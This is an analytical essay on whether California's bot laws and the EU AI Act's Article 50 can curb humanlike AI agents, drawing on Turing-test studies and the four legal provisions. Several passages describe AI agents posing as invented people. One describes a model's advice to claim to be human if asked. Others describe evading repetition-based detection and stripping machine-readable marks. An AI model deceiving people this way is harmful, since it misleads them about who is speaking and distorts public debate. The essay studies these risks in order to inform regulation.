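# Do Bot Disclosure Laws and Inauthenticity Rules Work Against Humanlike AI Agents?

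## Bots, AI agents and the steps from a rule to a penalty

Bot disclosure laws require automated accounts to say that they are automated. California passed an early one in 2018, and the European Union's AI Act has imposed a wider disclosure duty since August 2026. Social media companies also have their own rules, which let them remove accounts that mislead people about who runs them. California's law and the older platform rules date from a time when most people could spot an automated account fairly easily. Software can now pass for a person in conversation, so it is unclear whether these rules still have any effect.

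Bot disclosure laws and inauthenticity rules probably work against humanlike AI agents when the operators can be identified and located and have something to lose. A shop that hides its chatbot risks losing money and customers, so it has a reason to label it. An operator who already intends to deceive will not label a bot voluntarily, so enforcement depends on someone noticing the account and then tracing it. Humanlike AI makes these accounts harder to notice and no easier to trace. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

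### From scripts to agents

A bot is an online account whose posts or actions are wholly or mostly automated, though the exact definition varies by law. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts "are not the result of a person". People could disagree about whether this includes an account whose owner glances at each machine-written post before approving it.

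That wording doesn't depend on how good the software is, which is what has changed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410*, a 2025 analysis of a bill on bots, sorts chatbots into three kinds. The simplest offer buttons and walk the user through a flowchart. Rule-based ones scan a message for keywords and pick from prepared answers. The newest kind runs on AI trained on huge amounts of human dialogue, and can write replies that nobody prepared. The scripted kind descends from ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It matched patterns in what people typed, returned scripted lines, and often got stuck in loops.

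Scripted bots on social media were even cruder, since many just pasted the same message across accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that investigators usually rely on this repetition to catch coordinated accounts, looking for activity too similar to be explained by chance.

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps and acts online with little human input. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. A script's operator writes its messages, whereas an agent's operator writes a goal and perhaps a character, and the model composes each message to fit what the other person has just said. Schroeder and colleagues describe groups of such agents that keep their identities and memories over time, vary their tone, adjust to people's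 reactions and need hardly any supervision. Two hundred of them could push one opinion in two hundred different voices, at irregular hours, without the similarity that used to give bots away. The article is partly a forecast, and the researchers mark which parts are projection, but the individual components already exist.

### Can people tell?

A humanlike AI agent is one whose writing and conduct most people cannot tell from a person's. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides the best measurement of whether any exist. The experiment follows a design that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges text messages with two hidden partners at once, one human and one machine, and then tries to identify the human. The participants, 126 psychology students and 158 paid online recruits, played 1,023 games of up to five minutes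 each.

Judges decided that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, rather than the actual person, was the human in 73% of its games. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which anyone can download, reached 56%, which is not statistically different from guessing. ELIZA, which Jones and Bergen included to check that the judges were paying attention, got 23%. When Jones and Bergen tripled the length of the games to fifteen minutes, judges picked the newer GPT-5 over the human 59% of the time.

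Those high scores depended on the researchers' instruction to play a particular character, who was young, introverted, familiar with internet culture and prone to slang. When the researchers told the models only to convince the judge that they were human, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%. So humanlikeness, at least in these models, was largely the operator's choice. Jones calls producing it "relatively easy" in UC San Diego's news release on the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

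It is easy to get a model to impersonate a person. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) asked a model to write its own instructions for doing so. It produced a page of advice, including to forget details now and then and to claim to be human if asked. They then tested whether 36 judges could tell GPT-5.2 from a human in Finnish. They had predicted that the judges would succeed, because Finnish makes up little of what models learn from. The judges did no better than chance, with 17 final verdicts right, 16 wrong and three undecided. Slang misled them. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human 23 times and were right twice. The sample is small, and the researchers had matched the length of the machine's answers to the human's, which may have helped the machine.

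Would a more experienced public do better? Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots often. The judges who did best typed nonsense at their partners or tried known tricks for derailing a model, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Few people do that to a stranger in a comment thread. A judge in the experiment also knows that one of the two partners is a machine and can compare them side by side, whereas an ordinary reader has no such warning. (One thing does favour the ordinary reader, which is that an account may leave months of posts to look through, and nobody has tested judges on months.)

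Machines may still be able to detect AI-written text even where human readers are failing. In *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), more than 3,800 people read pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a human and one by a model, and tried to pick out the human's. On a sensitivity scale where zero means guessing, they scored 1.10 when the model was GPT-4 and 0.27 when it was GPT-5, which was still better than chance. GPT-5 scored about 2 as the judge. The texts evidently still contained traces of their origin, such as punctuation and typing errors, that human readers mostly failed to use.

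AI has been less convincing as a human in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogues, human judges were correct about 73% of the time. Results for group discussions are closer to those for text. For *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), researchers had models write whole online threads with several participants and asked people to identify the real ones. With threads of sixteen posts, people's accuracy was close to chance, but length made no significant difference overall, so the result for that length means little. The largest test, summarized by Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues in *Who are you?* (2026), was a game with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats. Players facing a bot recognized it 60% of the time.

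These figures differ because the tests differ, and several of the models are already old. Still, none of the figures supports a rule that relies on the public to spot a machine whose operator wants it to pass as human. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people question something that might be an AI, surveyed 503 British adults, and 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or a machine, mostly in customer service.

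### What an account is, and who is behind it

A disclosure duty is a legal requirement to tell people they are dealing with a machine. An inauthenticity rule is a platform's rule against misleading people about who is behind an account or how popular something is. Meta's version targets "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people.

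People often confuse disclosure duties with inauthenticity rules, but an account can break either one without breaking the other. Paid human commenters who pose as ordinary voters break an inauthenticity rule, but disclosure duties don't cover them because no machine is involved. Someone who secretly lets an AI post under her real name breaks only a disclosure duty, since readers still know whose opinions they are reading. Humanlike agents matter most when an account combines both deceptions by passing off an AI as a person who does not exist. Such an invented identity, with its name, picture and life story, is called a persona.

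### Five steps

For either kind of rule to bite, a series of things has to happen.

1. The rule binds someone, such as the account's owner or the company that supplies the AI.
2. The account discloses what it is, or it does not.
3. If it does not, someone notices.
4. Someone identifies the operator, meaning the person or organization behind the account.
5. A penalty follows.

An account that discloses has satisfied the rule, so the later steps apply only to accounts that stay silent. Most of the difficulty lies in those steps. The California committee recognized this when it wrote that "bad actors likely would not disclose that they are a bot". Specialists use "detection" for noticing that an account is automated and "attribution" for identifying who is behind it. Success at one does not bring success at the other, so a moderator can be certain that an account is automated and have no idea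 whose it is.

A platform can delete an account without learning who ran it, so an inauthenticity rule can work without attribution if deletion is a sufficient penalty. A court has to identify the person or company behind the account before it can impose a fine.

The chance that an operator is penalized is the product of the chances at each step, so it can be much lower than any one of them. If, to use invented numbers, enforcers notice half of all undisclosed accounts, trace a third of those, and penalize half of the operators they trace, one operator in twelve is penalized. A fine would then have to exceed twelve times the profit from the deception to deter someone who weighs only the expected fine against the profit. If better imitation cuts the share of accounts noticed from a half to a tenth, one operator in sixty is penalized, even though the law and the effort put into enforcing it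 haven't changed.

Disclosure can also fail in more than one place. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) distinguish a label on the screen, a hidden technical mark in the content that software can check, and the model's honest answer when someone asks whether it is an AI. Whoever deploys the chatbot can leave the label off. Technical marks need cooperation between the developer and the platforms. An honest answer depends mostly on how the developer trained the model.

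### Four cases

Four invented but ordinary cases show how differently the steps go.

The first is a shop's sales chatbot, which answers questions under the name "Emma" and recommends products. The shop has a registered address and a brand, so attribution is easy, and customers who feel tricked know whom to complain about. If the chatbot doesn't disclose that it is a bot, the likely reason is that someone thought a human name would sell better.

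Next, suppose a political campaign invents supporters. A staff member creates a few hundred personas, including nurses and retired teachers, and has an agent run them in local discussion groups. Like the shop, the campaign is subject to the law and is a known organization in the same country. But it has a strong reason to hide its connection to the personas, and they can reply to each other. *The Collective Turing Test* simulated roughly this situation. An enforcer has to notice the accounts and then prove whose they are, preferably before the vote.

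A foreign network running an open-weight model is even harder to act against. Anyone can download and run such a model without its maker seeing how it is used, so no AI company can monitor the network's requests or cut off its access. The operators may live in a country that will not extradite them, or may work for its government. Even if a disclosure law covers them, it has no practical force. That leaves platforms to detect and remove the network's accounts, and the network can open new ones.

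In the last case, which involves no bad actor, a private person who has no time for evening meetings sets an agent to argue against a zoning plan in her town's online forum, under her own name. Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish agents that act for a user from agents that speak as the user, and hers does both. She may not be bound by any rule, because California's law concerns sales and votes in elections, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do not count personal, non-professional users among those who must label what an AI writes.

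Her silence does matter in the forum, though, because the forum exists for deliberation, that is, public discussion meant to form opinions or decisions. Schroeder and colleagues stress that a crowd's judgment is worth more than an expert's only while its members judge independently. If forty residents each send an agent built on the same model, the council receives forty letters but fewer than forty independent opinions. Schroeder and colleagues also allow that personal AI, openly disclosed, could bring in people who now lack the time or the fluency in the language to take part, so it would be odd to treat her like the foreign network.

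### What "work" could mean

Someone who says that a bot law works may mean that lawful businesses comply with it, that it deters covert operators, or that readers can tell who is speaking. The shop's chatbot is a test of compliance, and a law could get nearly all such businesses to comply while having no effect on the campaign or the foreign network.

Schroeder and colleagues want to make deception more expensive and discovery more likely, but they do not expect any defense to be foolproof. By that standard, a rule can succeed even if many covert accounts survive, as long as they become noticeably more expensive to run. Outsiders will struggle to judge whether a rule has succeeded, because they see the accounts that enforcers catch but hardly ever learn of those that people were deterred from running.

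Readers' ability to recognise bots is the hardest of the three to settle, because compliance could improve or weaken it. The California committee expected honest labels to teach people how common bots are and so make them more watchful. It is just as possible that people who get used to labels will assume an unlabelled account is human. In that case, every shop that labels its bots makes the campaign's invented nurses slightly more believable.

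## California's bot disclosure law

California's law was a response to Russian operators' use of bots during the 2016 presidential election. The bots posted about the candidates and, according to *California Regulates Online Bots*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley, about race, immigration and other divisive subjects. State Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced the bill, SB 1001, in 2018. Governor Jerry Brown signed it that September, and it took effect on July 1, 2019.

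The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) is much narrower than most summaries of it. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California only if the operator intends to mislead that person about whether the account is a bot, and does so in order to "knowingly" deceive them about the "content" of what it communicates. The deception must also be aimed at a purchase or sale, or at influencing a vote in an election. An operator who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

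### Which accounts count

The law's definition of a bot includes the qualifier "all or substantially all", which exempts ordinary tools such as vacation auto-replies and scheduled tweets, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, pointed out. The qualifier also leaves a gap for partly automated accounts. In *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure*, an article for the Association of Business Trial Lawyers, the litigator Richard Schwartz suggests that a customer-service account might not be a bot if an employee takes over after the first few exchanges. The statute gives no percentage, so a campaign whose staff wrote every fifth post by hand could argue that its accounts were not bots, and it might win.

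The phrase "the result of a person" poses an odder problem, since the statute defines "person" to include corporations. On a literal reading, anything a company's chatbot writes is the result of a person, namely the company. A court would almost certainly reject that reading because it would defeat the law's purpose, but a draft of AB 410, a 2025 bill to widen the law, used "human being" instead.

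In its analysis of AB 410, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrongly describes the existing law as covering accounts that "mimic or behave like the account of a person". The enacted definition contains no such test, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) describes it correctly. The mistake probably comes from an early draft of SB 1001. It matters because the law can reach a bot that poses as a charity or a news site, even though such a bot mimics no individual.

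A bot on a small shop's website or in a town forum can break the law. The ban applies to bots that communicate "online", which the statute defines as any public-facing website or app, with no minimum size. The statute does define an "online platform" as a site or app with at least ten million monthly US visitors, but it uses that term only in a later clause, which frees the service providers of such platforms, such as web hosts, from any duty. The ABTL article wrongly concludes from the threshold that bots on retail websites are unaffected, and EFF made the same mistake when it praised the threshold for sparing small businesses and community forums.

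The sale-or-vote condition may be broader than it looks. Cooley warned that a customer-service bot could meet it by gently suggesting an upgrade, and that posts about divisive issues might count as influencing a vote even if they mention no candidate. An account that only relays information could conceal its automation without breaking this law, as in Schwartz's example in the ABTL article of an account that posts highway patrol alerts. A bot that lobbies a city council or a regulator could too, since their decisions aren't elections.

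Disclosure has to be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot talks to. Schwartz thinks the word "bot" in the account's name or biography would probably be enough. That reading is generous, since someone who sees a single reply in a thread may never open the biography. The law also doesn't separately require a bot to answer truthfully when asked whether it is human.

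### True claims from a fake speaker

Suppose an invented nurse correctly posts that a ballot measure would close her hospital's night clinic. Has the operator deceived anyone about the "content" of the communication?

On a narrow reading, a bot that makes a true claim while hiding that it is a bot does not deceive people about the content of its post. The statute lists the intent to mislead about identity as a separate condition. If hiding the machine were enough to deceive people about content, the condition about content would add nothing, and courts avoid interpretations that make part of a statute redundant. An earlier draft, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2018) summarized it, required only an intention to mislead and a missing disclosure, so legislators appear to have added the words about content on purpose.

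On a broader reading, the content includes what speakers claim about themselves. "I have worked nights there for twenty years" is false if no such nurse exists, and it is why readers believe the rest. A court could well take a middle position, in which a false autobiography counts as deception about content but an argument posted under a human-sounding name, without false personal claims, does not.

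That compromise would still let operators make contentious opinions look more popular than they are, which, according to the ABTL article, is the harm that concerned legislative staff. If two hundred bots each post a sound argument, none of the messages has false content, but together they mislead readers about how many people hold the view.

AI agents also make this condition harder to prove because an agent's operator may never have read its messages, whereas the operator of a scripted bot knew what its messages said. An operator who hasn't read the messages may not have "knowingly" deceived anyone about their content. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) noted, before chatbots could hold a conversation, that bots regularly produce content that neither programmer nor user could have clearly anticipated. An operator who told an agent to pose as a nurse would have trouble pleading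 ignorance, but one who told it only to "be persuasive" would have a better defense. An operator who has read the statute can also add one line of text instructing the agent never to make claims about itself.

### The four cases

The law can apply to the shop whose chatbot is called "Emma", whatever the size of its website. The human name and the missing label are fairly good evidence of an intent to mislead, and Emma's purpose is to sell. If everything Emma tells customers about the products is true, the shop can argue that it deceived nobody about content, but that argument fails if Emma adds that she wears the boots herself. A sensible shop would add a line to the chat window saying that Emma is a bot, which protects it completely.

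The campaign with invented supporters is the kind of case the legislators had in mind. If its personas post about a candidate or a ballot measure and tell stories about their lives, the campaign meets every condition. Its best defense would be that staff wrote or approved enough of the posts that the accounts don't count as bots.

As written, the law also covers the foreign network, because it defines "person" to include governments and the network's readers are in California, but this makes no practical difference.

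The law does not cover the resident with the zoning plan as long as the town council decides the matter. If the plan went to the voters instead, she would be closer to being covered. But she posts under her own name and argues for what she believes, so it is hard to see how she would be deceiving anyone about the content of her posts.

### Who would enforce it

The statute does not name an enforcer or set a penalty. In California, private people can sue under such a law only if the legislature showed that it intended to let them, a test the state's Supreme Court applied in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010). In the ABTL article, Schwartz found no sign of that intent in SB 1001's legislative history and concluded that a court would probably not allow private suits.

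That leaves older laws, such as the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. Perkins Coie (2019), another law firm, noted that the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under this statute. Customers can also sue under it, using the bot law to show that the conduct was unlawful, but only if they lost money or property, and they cannot collect the penalties. Schwartz also notes that a deceived customer would usually have an ordinary fraud claim. A deceived voter is worse off, because it is hard to prove how they would otherwise have voted or what the loss was worth.

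The total penalty depends on how violations are counted, at up to $2,500 each. If a campaign runs 300 personas and each persona is one violation, the maximum is $750,000. If each persona posts twenty times and every post counts, the maximum is $15 million, which would frighten most campaigns. But the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices, and a court might decide that a campaign arguing about a ballot measure is not doing business. The bot law's election provision would then carry no penalty, though the campaign could still be liable under any other laws it had broken.

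The state did not plan for much enforcement either. The Assembly's appropriations committee estimated that investigating and prosecuting violations would cost "tens of thousands of dollars", which the ABTL article equates to less than the cost of one full-time lawyer.

Early drafts would have required platforms to let users report suspected bots, respond to the reports and regularly update the Attorney General on them. A later draft gave platforms 72 hours to decide whether to label or remove a reported bot. EFF (2018), in a letter to Hertzberg, objected that platforms would mislabel real people, such as users who hide their location for privacy or who dictate their posts because of a disability. It also said that tests for bots work badly on "centaurs", accounts that a human and a machine run together. Legislators dropped these requirements for platforms.

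EFF's objection has held up, because ordinary users' reports about humanlike accounts would now be little better than guesses, and a 72-hour deadline would have encouraged platforms to act on them. But dropping the duties also left nobody responsible for noticing undisclosed bots, and it left the state with no count of suspected violations.

### The record since 2019

Three legislative committees analyzed AB 410 in 2025, and the analyses by the Assembly committee, the Senate Judiciary Committee and the California Senate Appropriations Committee (2025) cite no prosecution or lawsuit under the existing law. One would expect them to mention a case if they knew of one, since it would have been useful to one side or the other whether it succeeded or failed. But the analyses are not a search of court records, and a complaint in one of California's 58 county trial courts could easily have gone unnoticed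 if it settled early or cited the bot law only to support another claim.

If the enforcement record really is empty, one possible explanation is that businesses read the law and labelled their bots, leaving prosecutors with little to do. Nobody seems to have counted labelled bots before and after July 2019, so there is no way to check this. Another possibility is that prosecutors never looked for violations. This second explanation requires fewer assumptions, given the tiny budget, the difficulty of proving an operator's intent, and that people fooled by a humanlike bot don't know they have anything to complain about.

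The Assembly committee cites Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2024, when the company estimated that about 3% of its accounts were fake and took action against 1.4 billion fake accounts. Most of those accounts probably didn't violate California's law, but some very likely did.

A lack of cases under the law weakens the claim that it deters covert operators by example, since no operator can have learned from another's penalty. A company with a legal department may still comply simply because the rule exists.

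### AB 410

Assemblymember Lori Wilson's AB 410 would have removed most of the current law's conditions. The version that reached the Senate defined a bot as any account or application that a reasonable person could take for a human and whose output was substantially all produced by generative AI. Anyone using such a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed itself in its first message, answered truthfully when asked, and did not otherwise mislead people about what it was. Prosecutors would no longer have needed to prove an intent to mislead, a deception about content, or a link to a sale or a vote. They could have sought $1,000 per violation, less than the Unfair Competition Law allows.

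Under that bill, the shop would have had to label Emma, the resident would have had to label her agent, and the campaign could no longer have argued that its nurses spoke the truth. But all of them could have avoided these requirements, because the bill applied only to bots that communicate autonomously, and the Assembly committee explained that this exempted bots with some form of human oversight. A campaign worker who skims a page of posts and clicks "approve" might provide enough oversight to qualify.

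AB 410 passed the Assembly 77 to 2 in June 2025 and the Senate Judiciary Committee 13 to 0 in July, with Microsoft among its supporters. On August 29 the Senate Appropriations Committee held it "under submission", which shelves a bill without a public explanation. Cost is an unconvincing reason, because the committee's own analysis found no significant impact on the state's Department of Justice, though it listed unknown court costs, at roughly $10,500 per court day. The bill carried over into 2026, according to CCIA, a computer and communications trade association, but *CA AB410*, on the legislative tracker LegiScan, shows no action after August 2025.

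A different bill, SB 1159, addressed a problem the 2018 law does not cover. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee (2026) described how a company's AI-powered platform generated more than 20,000 comments to a Southern California air quality agency against a proposed rule. SB 1159 would limit participation under the state's public-comment and records laws to humans and legally recognized entities, but it would not require anyone to label bots.

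### The free-speech objection

In a May 2018 letter, EFF criticized a draft that covered every bot, whatever its purpose. EFF argued that bots often carry the speech of the people who write or run them, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech restricts laws that force a speaker to say something. A compulsory label can also spoil the message, as in EFF's example of an artist whose work depends on the audience not knowing whether a person or a program is behind the account. EFF also feared that the state could not enforce the rule without unmasking anonymous speakers.

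After legislators confined the law to sales and elections, EFF called the result "a crucial victory". The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* goes further and presents the law as a possible template. The law's defenders value its narrowness, which also gives a humanlike agent several ways around it.

Lamo and Calo argue that a general duty to disclose fits poorly with the specific commercial and political harms that legislators cite, and that once such a duty exists, private companies and other governments can build on it to censor speech. Their most practical worry is that a person wrongly accused of being a bot may have to reveal her identity to prove that she is human. Humanlike AI has made this worse, because in 2019 she could perhaps have cleared herself by holding a conversation, which a machine can now do too. Oakland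 Privacy, a local advocacy group that opposed both AB 410 and SB 1159, said it did not want officials to be able to answer unwelcome speech with "you're not human, you're an AI".

The Assembly committee set out the reply in 2025. It quoted the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, who argues that an AI has no more free-speech rights than a toaster, so a restriction on AI matters constitutionally only if it restricts a human. It also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media moderation. Her opinion suggests that the link between a person's protected expression and a machine's output can weaken as the machine makes more of the decisions. The committee noted that courts usually review disclosure requirements more leniently than limits on what people may say. Under AB 410, a bot could discuss anything as long as it disclosed that it was a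 bot.

Sunstein's and Barrett's points are less help against covert campaigns than they first appear. Someone who tells an agent to argue against a ballot measure is using it to express a political view, and the committee itself quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh and his co-authors conceding that carefully crafted AI output may be a conduit for a person's own ideas. The argument from disclosure is better, because it works even if the operator's speech has full protection. A label takes nothing away from an argument except the pretense that a human is making it. (For the artist, of course, the pretense may be the point.)

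Addressing the worry about unmasking would still require a way for people to prove they are human without giving their names. It is also unsettled whether a state may single out elections, where courts protect speech most strongly. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, recommends broadening the law's commercial provisions, partly so that the law does not appear to target political speech. Courts may not rule on these questions soon, since people have little reason to challenge a law that nobody enforces.

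### Laws for known sellers

Since AB 410 stalled, California has put new duties on companies that openly offer chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609, which covers customer-service chatbots, on September 28, 2026, according to *AB 1609* on the bill tracker GovBuddy. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill before its passage, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must disclose these chatbots and connect customers to a human within 15 minutes of a request, or within an hour by appointment. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones. The duties begin in 2027, according to *California, legge anti chatbot* (Violante, 2026). If the shop's annual revenue exceeded $500 million, the law would give it a second reason to label Emma.

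Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, face stricter rules. California's SB 243, from 2025, applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to Californians. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that the operator must disclose the AI whenever a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and nobody has to prove an intent to deceive. Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Mayer Brown (2025). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment adds independent child-safety audits. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) summarizes New York's companion law, which requires reminders at set intervals, and a broader Maine rule for businesses whose chatbots could pass for staff. These laws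 are far easier to enforce than SB 1001 because the seller, like the shop, is already known. The campaign's invented nurses are not a product with a known seller, and the people who read their posts do not know that there is anyone to sue.

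## The EU AI Act's duty to reveal AI

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is also easiest to enforce against known sellers, but it covers much more than companion apps and customer service. Since August 2, 2026, it has required AI systems that talk to people to reveal that they are AI. Unlike California's 2018 law, it does not depend on a sale, a vote or an intent to deceive, so even a chatbot that recommends library books has to say it is AI. This duty falls on whoever makes the AI system, while whoever uses it has a narrower duty to label certain things they publish.

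The article sets four duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI (paragraph 1) and must put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate (paragraph 2). Deployers must tell people when an AI reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data (paragraph 3), though this duty hardly concerns online accounts. They must also label deepfakes and some published text (paragraph 4).

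The article is short, and most of the detail comes from guidelines. The European Commission (2026), the EU's executive, approved their content on July 20 but left formal adoption until the translations were ready. By November 5, the Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered them in 23 languages and described them as adopted. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. Their guidance on AI agents in particular goes well beyond the article's wording.

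### Makers and users

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. One organization can be both.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act has no legal definition of an agent. They argue that an agent still meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers software that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Commission agrees, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. Article 50 is probably the Act's main requirement for an agent that sells boots or argues about a zoning plan.

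Agents are often built on models made by someone else. A developer can build its own AI system by connecting another company's language model to a browser and a set of social media accounts. As Nannini and colleagues explain, the Act then regulates the model and the agent separately, and they may have different providers. Article 50 applies to the agent. The European Commission encourages companies that only supply a model to build in transparency measures, but the article doesn't require them to.

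### Talking to people

Article 50(1) applies to AI systems whose providers intend them to interact directly with people. The European Commission takes interaction to mean a two-way exchange that is conversational or responsive. A single question and answer is enough, and the AI may start the exchange. Simple automation, such as an out-of-office email or a rule-based quick reply, does not count as AI. A script that pastes one slogan across a thousand accounts is therefore a bot under California law but is not covered by Article 50, which does cover an agent that writes its own replies.

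The Commission's examples of interactive systems include "AI bots on social networks and media", so an account in a comment thread can qualify without a chat window. An account that publishes posts but cannot reply is a harder case because it lacks the two-way exchange. However, the Commission also mentions AI content that elicits a human response, which a provocative post does. If paragraph 1 doesn't apply to such an account, only the deployer's duty to label published text is left.

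Under paragraph 31 of the guidelines, the duty covers any agent that can interact with the person instructing it or with other people during a task, such as making bookings, handling correspondence or negotiating a contract. Providers often cannot know in advance whom an agent will meet. In that case, the European Commission expects them to design the agent to disclose that it is AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. This also applies to agents that work in teams with other agents.

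Paragraph 31 also requires agents to disclose the person on whose behalf they are acting. If agents obeyed, an invented nurse's profile would name the campaign that runs her as well as disclose that she is an AI, so enforcers would know whom to fine. But Article 50(1) only requires providers to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission derives the duty to disclose the person behind the agent from a need for transparency about delegated authority and accountability. A provider could argue in court that the Commission has invented a duty that legislators did not enact, and might win.

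One prominent notice before the first contact is usually enough, but conversations with children, financial or health advice, and AI companions are likely to need reminders. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused about it. The European Commission rejects several measures when companies use them on their own, including a line in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark, the word "assistant", and a technical remark that the system "uses LLMs".

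Each new person has their own first interaction with the system, and a notice is inadequate if people can easily miss it under normal conditions. This is probably stricter than California's law, under which the word "bot" in an account's biography may be enough. But the guidelines don't discuss biographies, and providers may choose how to give notice.

### When the AI is obvious

A provider need not disclose that a system is AI if this would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard that the European Commission borrows from consumer law. The provider must judge what an average member of the system's likely audience would notice. The provider cannot rely on the exception if the system is open to a general public that includes children or others who would find the AI less obvious.

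The Commission wants to limit the exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt". A coding assistant open only to professional developers qualifies, and so does a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game. A help-desk chatbot on a public website does not, and neither does a robotic pet that closely resembles a real one. General awareness that chatbots exist isn't enough.

The exception covers only AI that people can easily recognize, so it narrows as AI gets better at imitating humans. GPT-4.5, when playing a character, usually fooled Jones and Bergen's judges, who knew to look for a machine. A company could hardly argue that such a model is obviously artificial to a stranger who isn't expecting one. More humanlike AI therefore makes the legal duty to disclose clearer, though it also makes undisclosed accounts harder to find.

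A separate exception covers systems that the law authorizes to detect, investigate or prosecute crimes. The Commission gives an AI undercover agent as an example. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public still has to disclose that it is AI.

### Marked text and unmarked likes

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems generate, in a form that software can read. They can use, for example, a watermark, which is a hidden statistical or visual pattern, or metadata attached to the file. Providers must also make a means of detection available so that a person or a platform can check content. The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and able to work across different companies' systems, as far as this is technically feasible.

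The duty covers text that an agent writes for people to read. According to the European Commission, actions that nobody is meant to perceive directly, such as web requests or browser actions, are not synthetic content and need no mark. An agent's "likes" therefore need no mark, since the agent makes them by clicking a button or sending a request to the platform's server. The Commission says very short outputs, such as single words or image captions, need no mark either.

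Alan Chan, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, had argued for the opposite eight months earlier in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* (2025). He worried that people would mistake an agent's likes and shares for human opinion. People do act on what looks popular, as Chan illustrates with the 2021 rush to buy stock in the video game retailer GameStop.

His legal argument concerns the word "outputs". Article 50(2) requires providers of systems generating synthetic audio, image, video or text to mark "the outputs of the AI system", and the Act's definition of an AI system includes "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" in its list of outputs. A purchase or a like is arguably such a decision. The list also begins with "such as", so other outputs can count, and many agents' actions take the form of text anyway.

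The Commission instead reads "outputs" as the synthetic content listed earlier in the same sentence, which is probably the more natural reading. A like is not audio, an image, video or text in any ordinary sense. But the Commission excludes browser actions because people don't perceive them directly, and that reason fits likes badly. Although people don't see the click itself, its purpose is to raise a count that they do see.

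Chan thinks that marking actions would take little effort. A web request is structured text, so a provider could add one line labeling it as AI-generated. To prevent forgery, the provider could sign the mark with a private cryptographic key, and anyone could check the signature against the provider's public key. The mark could also include the provider's identity and a pseudonymous tag for the user. A platform that caught an agent breaking its rules could report the tag to the provider, which could cut off the user without revealing to the platform who they were.

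Chan also concedes that anyone able to edit the request can delete the line, that platforms may receive the mark and never show it to users, and that a bare "AI" label will mean little once AI generates most content. So marking would identify people who use a commercial agent unmodified, but a network running its own software would remove the mark. Chan suggests that platforms and users could come to demand a mark as evidence of trust and reject anything without one, as web browsers came to expect encrypted connections. An agent would then need its label to get access. This depends on platforms rather than on Article 50, though the Commission mentions the EU's digital identity wallets as one way for an agent to prove what it is.

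An agent that only likes and shares other people's posts probably falls outside the whole article currently, because it holds no conversation, generates no content and publishes no text. A campaign could run two hundred such agents to make a position look popular without breaching any of the four duties.

Chan notes that text has less room than images or audio for a hidden pattern marking it as AI-generated, and short text, like many social media posts, has even less. The duty also exempts standard editing, which the European Commission says includes AI translation. A foreign network that writes its propaganda by hand and has a model translate it would therefore produce fluent posts that need no machine-readable mark.

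### Labels on text about public matters

Under Article 50(4), a deployer (the organization behind the posts) that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must visibly disclose that AI generated it. The European Commission interprets each part of this duty broadly. Text counts as published if a fairly large and indeterminate group of people can read it, as on a public forum but not in a small closed chat group. Informing the public includes sharing opinions as well as facts. Matters of public interest can be local, and one of the Commission's examples is an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision.

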